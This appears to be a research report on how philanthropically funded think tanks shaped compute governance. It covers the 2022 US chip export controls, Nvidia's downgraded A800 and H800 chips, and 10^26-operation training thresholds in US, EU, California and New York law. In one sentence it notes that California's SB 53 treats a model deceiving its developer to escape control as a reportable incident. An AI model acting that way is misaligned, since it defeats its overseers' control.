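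- In October 2021, Heim (2021), in *Compute governance and conclusions*, published the third part of a series on compute and transformative AI.
- By March 2022, Open Philanthropy had recommended a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities for AI governance research that might inform its own grantmaking strategy.
- In August 2022, Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, submitted GovAI's evidence to a British review of computing.
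- In September 2022, Open Philanthropy funded GovAI's workshop on compute governance.
- In October 2022, the United States imposed its chip controls on China.

That autumn, the funder also commissioned a survey to clarify its options. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people about their overall plans for managing AI risk and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. Of these, 107 people replied. Muehlhauser later referred readers to the survey but did not attribute any of his choices to it.

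*12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) proposed security features on advanced chips, tracking of those chips with licences for large clusters, and a way to shut down large clusters quickly. It also proposed export controls on powerful models, licences to develop frontier models, stricter security and testing, funding for safety and security research, an antitrust exemption for safety work, incident reporting and clearer liability.

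He argued that security features on chips could help governments to verify compliance with export rules and domestic law, or to intervene in an emergency. Tracking chips would reveal large clusters, and without it a developer could evade other rules by using undeclared compute. He based his case for regulating AI at all on a survey in which half of the responding experts saw a reasonable chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

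The list was firmer than anything in the 2020 post, but Muehlhauser still thought that any of the measures might do more harm than good. He presented them as his own opinions, not those of Open Philanthropy or of Anthropic, where he was an unpaid board member without shares. In 2022 he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chipmaking and AI research, but a year later he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner.

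### Do export controls pass the funder's own test?

Muehlhauser was not ready to recommend controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the best-known compute policy of the time. He deliberately left them off the list, explaining that they had "both pros and cons".

The case for compute governance begins with competition between countries. Barnett argues that a country slowing its own AI development risks falling behind its competitors. If export controls slow China, American developers might have more time for safety work without losing their lead. But they might instead use that lead to speed up development, in which case the controls would not improve safety.

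However, a government that sees export controls as an attempt to hold it back may put more money into AI and become less willing to cooperate. Barnett thinks that almost any lasting restraint on AI will need international verification, so worse relations could do more harm than a temporary lead does good. People who worry about the same risks still disagree about the controls. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* finds some truth in many of the competing plans, which include both imposing export controls on China and removing them.

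A narrower dispute concerns the supply chain. Muehlhauser thought that controls on chipmaking equipment helped to preserve a single worldwide supply chain, to which governments could later attach other safeguards. Sastry and colleagues warned that denying China chips gives it a reason to build its own. Both can be right, because a ban on chips makes a separate industry more rewarding to build, while a ban on equipment makes it harder to build. If China succeeded anyway, the United States would have weakened the control over the supply chain that made compute attractive.

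Muehlhauser's calculation depends heavily on these judgements. If export controls had a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, their expected value would be zero. Nobody can estimate the real probabilities with much confidence. Evidence about how far the controls have slowed China would settle only part of the question, since a slower rival may also be more hostile. Judging by what Muehlhauser published in 2023, the controls had not clearly passed his test.

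The funder could still have good reasons to support work on chip controls. Muehlhauser thought that the controls might be a necessary complement to measures he did favour, and that maintaining them would require technically skilled officials. Even someone who doubts the policy could support the Institute for Security and Technology's project on compliance with the chip rules, because easily evaded controls may provoke a rival without slowing it much.

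### Stated reasons and likely ones

Muehlhauser's stated reasons concern monitoring, enforcement and emergency shutdown. He did not compare compute with data, algorithms and talent in any of these posts to explain why he preferred it. Sastry and colleagues compared them in February 2024, ten months after his list appeared, so their paper can't have prompted the list. Earlier work by Heim and others at GovAI could have, and the 2022 workshop shows that the funder was paying attention. It is reasonable to infer from the timing that GovAI persuaded the funder, but the funder may also have encouraged GovAI to develop ideas it already found promising.

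The funder's way of forecasting AI probably mattered too. In 2021, Muehlhauser named OpenAI's studies of compute and scaling laws and Open Philanthropy's own reports on when transformative AI might arrive, alongside CSET's research on chips. One of the Open Philanthropy reports, by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI system able to do most human intellectual work more cheaply than people. A funder that forecast transformative AI by the computation needed to train it had an obvious reason to ask who controlled the hardware.

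Chip research also suited a funder that was short of researchers. Muehlhauser complained in 2021 that few people shared its focus on the very long-term future, and that it was hard to design useful projects for people who did not. Semiconductor research avoids much of this difficulty, because an analyst can work out which countries make lithography machines, and how long China would need to replace those machines, without having a view on human extinction.

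## Did research at CSET shape the 2022 chip export controls?

CSET probably did shape the controls, but more through its former staff than its papers. The US rule issued on 7 October 2022 closely followed CSET's published advice on chipmaking equipment, but on AI chips it imposed the kind of broad restriction that CSET's main paper on the subject had warned against. By then several former CSET researchers had joined the White House, and some former officials describe one of them as a key architect of the policy.

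### What CSET published

Saif Khan wrote most of CSET's main papers on chips. In April 2020, he and Alexander Mann explained in CSET's *AI Chips* how specialised chips run AI calculations faster by running others more slowly. They left export controls to other papers. Khan and Flynn (2020) addressed the controls that same month in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, written for the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. They wrote that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories but needed American, Japanese and Dutch equipment to run them. Without it, they argued, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future.

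*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) surveyed the controls already in force. In January 2021, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan 2021) mapped the industry and identified where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) made recommendations based on that map. Two months later, Khan, Will Hunt and Dahlia Peterson published a study of China's progress in producing its own chipmaking equipment, which CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* later cited.

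The recommendations rested on a weakness in China's spending. About 65% of its early chip subsidies went to factories and 17% to chip designers, but only 8% to equipment and materials. Even if the new factories succeeded, they would still depend on foreign suppliers. Khan proposed that the United States and its allies use that dependence first to try to slow the building of advanced factories and, if that failed, to try to slow Chinese chip design. Once either approach had kept China reliant on imported chips, they could control its access to them.

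Khan compared several cut-offs for the factory controls. The industry names each generation of chip manufacturing by a length in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer technology. If China could make nothing at 16 nm or below, its best home-made chips would cost about five times as much as the leading 5 nm chips for the same work. A cut-off at 28 nm would raise that to 13 times. Khan projected that it would also put $7.5 billion of equipment sales at risk in 2021, compared with $1.1 billion for a 16 nm cut-off.

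The best single target was lithography, the printing of circuits with light, but only Dutch and Japanese firms made the most important machines. If the Netherlands refused to cooperate, the United States and Japan could restrict other tools, such as etching and inspection equipment. Khan wanted a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-owned factories, because officials who reviewed applications case by case usually approved them.

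Khan was much more cautious about chips, arguing that governments should deny them to the Chinese state, the military's partners, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators, but keep exports "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses". Khan warned that a broad ban could irreparably harm the American industry, because Chinese companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips. For AI chips, Khan proposed that sellers report who bought them and how many. Governments could then impose narrow controls if a buyer was using them dangerously.

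### What the October 2022 rule required

BIS justified the new controls by China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) had six main parts:

1. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that reached two limits, one on performance and one on the speed of its links to other chips. Computers containing such a chip also needed one.
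2. The requirement extended to chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or tools. Lawyers call this a foreign direct product rule. It prevented Chinese firms from simply ordering the same chips from TSMC in Taiwan.
3. Some weaker chips needed a licence if the exporter knew that they were for a large Chinese supercomputer, defined as one capable of 10^17 high-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet.
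4. Certain chipmaking tools needed a licence. So did any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help to make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. The cut-offs were 16/14 nm for logic chips, 18 nm for working memory and 128 layers for flash memory.
5. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to supply or service equipment for such factories, even if the equipment was foreign.
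6. A further foreign direct product rule restricted sales to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign bodies that need special licences.

BIS would presume denial for most applications, but it would decide case by case on those involving factories in China that belonged to firms from America or certain friendly countries. It expected about 1,700 extra applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and computers.

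The equipment controls took effect on the day of the announcement and the chip limits two weeks later. BIS did not ask for public comments first. It later argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on important equipment.

The performance limit multiplied the number of bits in each operation by the trillions of operations a chip could do per second. The multiplication put chips that work with short and long numbers on one scale. A chip reached the limit of 4,800 with either of these combinations:

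16 bits × 300 trillion operations = 4,800

8 bits × 600 trillion operations = 4,800

A chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. If the links are slow, the chips spend more of their time waiting.

### How Nvidia got under the limit

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia rates the chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

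By November 2022, Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement for the A100, the A800. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* that its other main specifications matched or nearly matched the A100's. The A800 still scored 4,992 for performance, but a chip needed a licence under the new chip entry only if it reached both the performance and link-speed limits. Nvidia said nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the link-speed limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach it.

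A simple example shows why the slower links might not matter much. Suppose an A100 spends 80% of a training run calculating and 20% waiting for data from other chips. On an A800, the waiting takes 1.5 times as long:

0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1

The run takes 10% longer, and a buyer could make up most of the lost time with about 10% more chips. If the chips spent half their time waiting, the run would take 25% longer. The actual slowdown depends on the model and on how well engineers arrange the work. Wayne Lam, an analyst Lee interviewed, considered the A800 a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

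Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia altered its newer H100 in a similar way and sold it as the H800. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips outside its limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced that it was dropping the link-speed test. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 needed one.

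The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have avoided the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. Half an A100 would score only 2,496, but its density would still be 6.04. The new rule covered any data-centre chip that scored at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more, so the half-sized chip would need a licence too. Officials told reporters that the density test would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily, but on these figures dropping the link-speed test was already enough to cover the A800.

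BIS created a lighter procedure for data-centre chips somewhat below the main limits. Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) gives the range as scores from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or scores of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92. Exporters had to notify the government of planned sales to China, and officials had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. The revision also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, because Chinese firms had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

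The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses the performance score. Its January 2026 rule set a maximum score of 21,000 and a limit on memory speed for chips bound for China to qualify for case-by-case review.

### How closely the rule followed CSET's advice

| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | Rule, October 2022 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Restrict tools that China can't make | Licences for certain tools and for supplies to advanced factories | Close |
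| Cut-off for logic chips | 28 or 16 nm the most sustainable | 16/14 nm | Close |
| Chinese-owned factories | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Exact |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Possible exemption for those that obey chip controls | Case-by-case review | Close |
| Repairs | Restrict the technical data that repairers need | Licences for Americans who service equipment | Same aim, different method |
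| Supercomputers | Deny chips to supercomputing bodies | Presumption of denial | Close |
| Chips made abroad | Use the foreign direct product rule sparingly | Apply it to all chips above the limits | Broader |
| Allies | Act with other producers or not at all | Act alone | Opposite |
| AI chips for ordinary businesses | Monitor sales and permit them | Presumption of denial | Opposite |
| Cloud computing | Vet large purchases | No provision | Absent |

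CSET published proposals for most of the equipment policy 21 months before the government adopted it. It did not propose the best-known part of the rule, a ban on selling advanced AI chips to all of China.

On chips, Khan and BIS disagreed mainly about whether the United States could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Khan's plan depended on doing so. BIS argued that this had become much harder because the Chinese government was deliberately removing the barriers between civilian and military research. If any company might pass its chips or its results to the army, a list of forbidden users offers little protection. The 2023 notification procedure was closer to Khan's proposal for monitoring, but BIS applied it only to the weaker chips.

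The disagreement over allies is smaller than it looks in the table. Khan had written that by restricting its own tools, the United States would put "skin in the game" and encourage the Dutch and Japanese to join. Alan Estevez, who oversaw BIS, used the same phrase in October 2022 to explain why the United States had gone first. The phrase is too common to prove that Estevez had read Khan, but the reasoning is the same. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow.

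BIS did not cite CSET when it explained its reasons for the 2022 rule. It relied on a US intelligence assessment and its own earlier notices about Chinese organisations. CSET had submitted a formal comment to BIS on semiconductor supply chains, but the comment was about disruptions such as natural disasters and geopolitical crises. The published documents do not show whether the officials who drafted the rule used Khan's work.

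### From CSET to the White House

Interviews provide better evidence. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, many anonymously. It reports that by 2021, Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Khan and other CSET alumni had joined the Biden administration, working at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and at the White House science office. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them as they turned their ideas into a plan to restrict chipmaking equipment, which they later extended to AI chips.

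Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who united the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments behind it. While at CSET, Chhabra co-wrote a February 2020 paper on cooperating with allies on AI, according to CSET's list of publications. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET was one of the two most influential organizations outside government on the subject.

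This is strong evidence that people from CSET helped make the policy, and fairly good evidence that they used what they had learned there. But anonymous officials may exaggerate the role of colleagues they admire, and The Wire China quotes no memo or draft showing that a CSET recommendation was adopted in the rule. Matheny also left the White House in June 2022, four months before the controls were published, although Biden had approved them by early that year.

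The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), citing documents obtained under freedom of information law, reports that Matheny hired Buchanan, then head of CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and similar institutions. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

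Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers rather than CSET's donors paid for Buchanan's government work. The documents contain less about chips than about employment. The Examiner bases its account of Buchanan's part in the export controls on the news site Semafor, which had called Buchanan one of the controls' key architects.

Buchanan told the Examiner that the job was done on leave from a Georgetown professorship, and that Buchanan had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Buchanan also said that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean that the centre or its donors dictated anyone's views. Such appointments have nevertheless drawn complaints from Congress.

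People other than former CSET staff also had a say. Commerce wrote the rules, and in 2023 its secretary, Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources. Three other agencies and the White House rejected the idea. BIS also worked on the new performance formula with its technical advisory committee, through which industry advises the agency.

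### Would the controls have come without CSET?

The first Trump administration had already put in place many of the tools for such controls. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, but suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration responded with a foreign direct product rule for Huawei, which stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to block sales of ASML's most advanced machines.

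Khan cited TSMC's compliance with the Huawei rule as proof that the method worked. CSET was therefore learning from the government as well as advising it. The Trump measures mainly targeted named companies, however, while the 2022 rule set technical limits for a whole country. To write that rule, officials needed to know which tools China could not replace and where to set the limits, and Khan's research covered both. BIS later said the chip and equipment controls targeted "key gateway items" that China did not make for itself, which is very close to Khan's idea of a chokepoint.

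Other advisers were making similar proposals. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, also joined the administration and worked on the policy. The commission had a tie to CSET through Matheny, who was a commissioner. CNAS, another philanthropically funded group, recommended tighter equipment controls in cooperation with allies.

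The new administration's leaders may also have wanted the policy before they hired people to write it. According to The Wire China, the future officials received instructions to start on equipment controls as early as Biden's transition. Sullivan may have chosen CSET staff because they could carry out a decision that was already partly made. But Khan and Flynn had published their argument months earlier, so CSET could also have influenced that decision.

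The events of 2022 explain the timing of the controls better than they explain the policy itself. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with military exercises around the island. That month the administration told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. A former official said the exercises made work already "well under way" more urgent.

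The Biden administration would probably have tightened the equipment controls somewhat without CSET, given the precedents set under Trump and the commission's advice. It seems less likely to have issued such a detailed rule in under two years without officials who had already spent years on the subject. No public evidence shows what Sullivan would have done with a different staff.

Open Philanthropy is easier to credit here than the funder of an older institution would be, because CSET could hardly have existed on the same scale without its founding grant. But Matheny already had a record at IARPA and might have reached the White House anyway. The rule also does not look like part of the funder's own agenda, since Muehlhauser did not include chip export controls in the list of policy ideas he published six months after the rule.

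## How did a compute threshold get into law, and who put it there?

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had proposed the same figure to Congress four months earlier, and RAND staff supplied drafts for the order. This is more direct evidence of influence than there is for the chip controls, because the people who worked on those had already left CSET for the government. There is much less evidence of influence on the later laws in Europe, California and New York.

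### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins. The estimate needs only the number of parameters, which is another name for the model's weights, and the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations needed per weight to train on one token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights after an error takes about four more.

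A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

These are roughly the figures for two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The smaller one is under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The larger one is at nearly four times that threshold, but would have to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

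For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula should count only those weights. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, whereas counting every parameter would wrongly give 6 × 10^25. The formula also leaves out later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing rules rely on self-reported figures, so regulators mostly have to trust the developers' arithmetic.

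### From RAND's testimony to the executive order

In June 2023, Matheny asked the government to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, in testimony to the House science committee titled *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023). He offered 10^26 operations as an example of a large training run. That September, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, made six proposals to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), four about AI and two about screening orders for synthetic DNA. Like Matheny, Alstott had worked at IARPA and the White House.

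The order followed on 30 October. The table compares its text, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), with the two testimonies.

| Subject | Matheny, June 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Report those above 10^26 operations | Security duties above 10^26 | Report those above 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data |
| Clusters | Report those above 1,000 AI chips | Report those above 10,000 advanced chips | Report those able to perform 10^20 operations a second |
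| Security of models | Set requirements in federal contracts | Require it during and after training | Report the measures taken |
| Cloud customers | Screen them before they train large models | Screen anyone running a very large computation | Plan rules for reporting foreign customers' large training runs |
| Safety | Assess risks before training and test before release | Independent assessment, with unsafe models held back | Report the results of the company's own tests |

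The figure for training runs is the same in all three columns. Alstott described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before", so the duty would apply to the next generation of models, not to products already on sale. The duty covered planned training as well as finished models, so the government could learn about a model before it was trained.

The order's cluster limit was equivalent to 100,000 H100s, at about 10^15 operations a second each. That was 100 times Matheny's figure and ten times Alstott's. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A company with 30,000 H100s could complete the same run in three months, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

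The order imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Its numerical thresholds were only defaults, because the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. This addressed one of the main objections to a fixed threshold.

In December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Senator Ted Cruz cited this report in a letter to RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) and added that, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also maintains that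 Open Philanthropy's money does not affect the substance of its advice, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with Bordelon.

RAND and Politico therefore agree that RAND helped with the order but disagree about how much of it RAND wrote. Cruz overstated the match when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessors and a way to hold back unsafe models, while the reporting section only required companies to share the results of their own tests. Alstott also wanted companies to keep their models secure, but the order required them to describe their security measures.

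The evidence for the order is strong on the first three grades. The idea appeared in print before the order, RAND's president acknowledged that the White House used RAND's help, and RAND staff wrote drafts. The shared figure of 10^26 adds some support, although anyone who wanted a round number just above the compute used for existing models might have chosen it.

It is less clear whether the duty would have existed without RAND. In July 2023, CNAS (2023) urged the White House science office to track data centres able to train frontier models, set minimum security standards for them and have them vet customers who used large amounts of compute. The White House could therefore have taken much of the plan from CNAS, though Open Philanthropy funded CNAS too. Matheny and Alstott also had government contacts that they had not gained through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND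 came two months before Matheny's testimony, but the grant pages do not show that it paid for the drafting.

### What happened to the federal threshold

President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term in January 2025, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. The AI diffusion rule, a regulation issued the same month that set worldwide limits on exports of AI chips, also used a threshold of 10^26, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May.

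Federal policy later returned to the most capable models but used a different test to identify them. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The results would set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order asks developers to let the government review such models shortly before release. Mondaq attributes the change to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

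The 2026 order keeps the idea of singling out the most powerful models but drops RAND's way of identifying them.

### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* listed the threshold as in force.

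The evidence that a funded group influenced this law reaches only the first grade. GovAI's work on compute and Matheny's testimony came before the Act, which became law in 2024, but the European figure is a tenth of the one RAND proposed, and the Act does not credit anyone with it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is GovAI's fullest defence of thresholds. It appeared in 2024, after European negotiators had agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, so it can't have suggested the figure, though it can help to explain or revise it.

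### California and New York

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to a July 2025 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Critics objected that fixed thresholds would eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones trained more efficiently. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for an alternative.

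Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It kept the 10^26 threshold but counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for initial training. Developers that meet this threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The term covers theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

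GovAI had some access to the process behind this law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models at Newsom's request, thanks GovAI's Markus Anderljung, among many others, for reviewing its draft. LawAI, a legal research group, also sent the working group comments on the draft. It agreed with the group that a compute threshold, combined with other measures, was better than a threshold based on the developer alone, and referred the group to Heim and Koessler's paper.

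This is some evidence of the second grade, but it shows only that GovAI's views reached the experts. It does not show which advice they took, or that anyone from GovAI wrote part of the bill. Technology companies also influenced the bill by lobbying successfully to weaken it, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

The 10^26 figure in California's bills probably came from Biden's order, which had already made it the national reporting threshold when SB 1047 used it. SB 53 kept the figure. If California's legislators did take it from the order, RAND influenced state law indirectly, even if it had no contact with them.

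People with ties to the funder have been more visible since the law passed. Scott Singer was the lead writer of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, and its other authors include two GovAI staff. Two more authors have since joined Coefficient Giving, and another now works at the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. The report came too late to shape SB 53, but it may affect how officials use the law. Some of its authors were involved earlier, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2025 report that Newsom had requested.

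New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also uses 10^26 operations. *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. That can only be partly right about New York, because the Carnegie Endowment compared the RAISE bill with SB 53 in July 2025, before either was law. The evidence that funded groups influenced New York's law is of the first grade, since RAND had proposed the same number two years earlier. The shared number does not show who advised the bill's sponsors.

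By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Congress could still override these laws. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

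### Does the threshold find the right models?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should prompt closer examination, not count as proof that a model is dangerous. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites them for this argument, alongside the point that compute is easy to measure.

A government's choice of threshold depends on which risks worry it more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses Heim and Koessler's work to compare three options. A threshold of 10^26, which it placed above the most advanced models of the time, would catch unpredictable new abilities. A threshold of 10^25 would catch models that might already have dangerous abilities. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but might burden many harmless models.

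Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in 2024. Hooker called them shortsighted and argued that the relationship between compute and risk is not stable, because more compute doesn't always mean more risk and developers can make a model more capable after training it. Cohere sells AI models and could have benefited from lighter regulation, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

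Hooker and the GovAI researchers agree that compute doesn't measure danger, but they disagree about whether it's still good enough for sorting models. That depends on which mistakes a compute threshold makes. It can require some paperwork from the developer of a harmless model, but it can also leave a dangerous model outside the law's scope unless officials can designate it anyway, as the European Commission can.

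Some models of concern fall below the American threshold. When SB 53 passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

*Beyond Training* describes four ways, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a powerful model without crossing a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an already trained model, or spend more compute each time the model runs. The last method needs no extra training compute. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at each answer.

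This substitution has limits. Forethought argues that a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute per answer. Developers need time to find training methods that let a model benefit from longer reasoning, but they have made progress. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, poses a similar problem, but some of the numbers are misleading. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled 8-billion-parameter model scored 86% on a mathematics competition. A 235-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% with nearly 60,000 times more training compute.

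That ratio can't include all the training behind the small model. By the formula above, training 8 billion parameters on just 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations, and 60,000 times that is 2.9 × 10^27, far more than the larger model is likely to have used. The comparison seems to count only the distillation step, leaving out the original training of both the small model and the model it learned from. It shows that once a powerful model exists, someone else can copy part of its ability with relatively little compute, but not that anyone could have created the ability from scratch with that little.

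### Should the threshold go up or down?

The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so after about 20 months a threshold set at the frontier is only a tenth of what leading models use and no longer singles them out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators might not have enough staff to deal with them all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation from Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Article 51(3) of the Act allows such updates but sets no formula for them.

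Barnett argues that if better training methods let developers train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, governments will have to lower it. By the estimates Barnett cites, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about seven months to two years. If a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, no threshold would work.

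Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A government that wants to watch the leading developers should raise it as they use more compute. One that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability must keep lowering it, and will have to supervise more and more developers. SB 53 allows either choice. From 2027, California's technology department must report every year on whether the law's definitions still fit.

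Forethought suggests two thresholds, for example 10^26 operations for ordinary models and 10^24 for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would have covered R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would have to track how much compute their customers used to run models, which the paper acknowledges would be more intrusive, because someone would have to find out what the chips were doing.

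Testing what a model can do, as Trump's 2026 order proposes for hacking, is more direct than guessing its abilities from compute. But the final test can't happen until the model is finished, and a thief may have had months to steal it by then. Alstott wanted security duties to apply during training, and a compute threshold is still useful for that because developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance.

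## What has CNAS done with its money for chip security?

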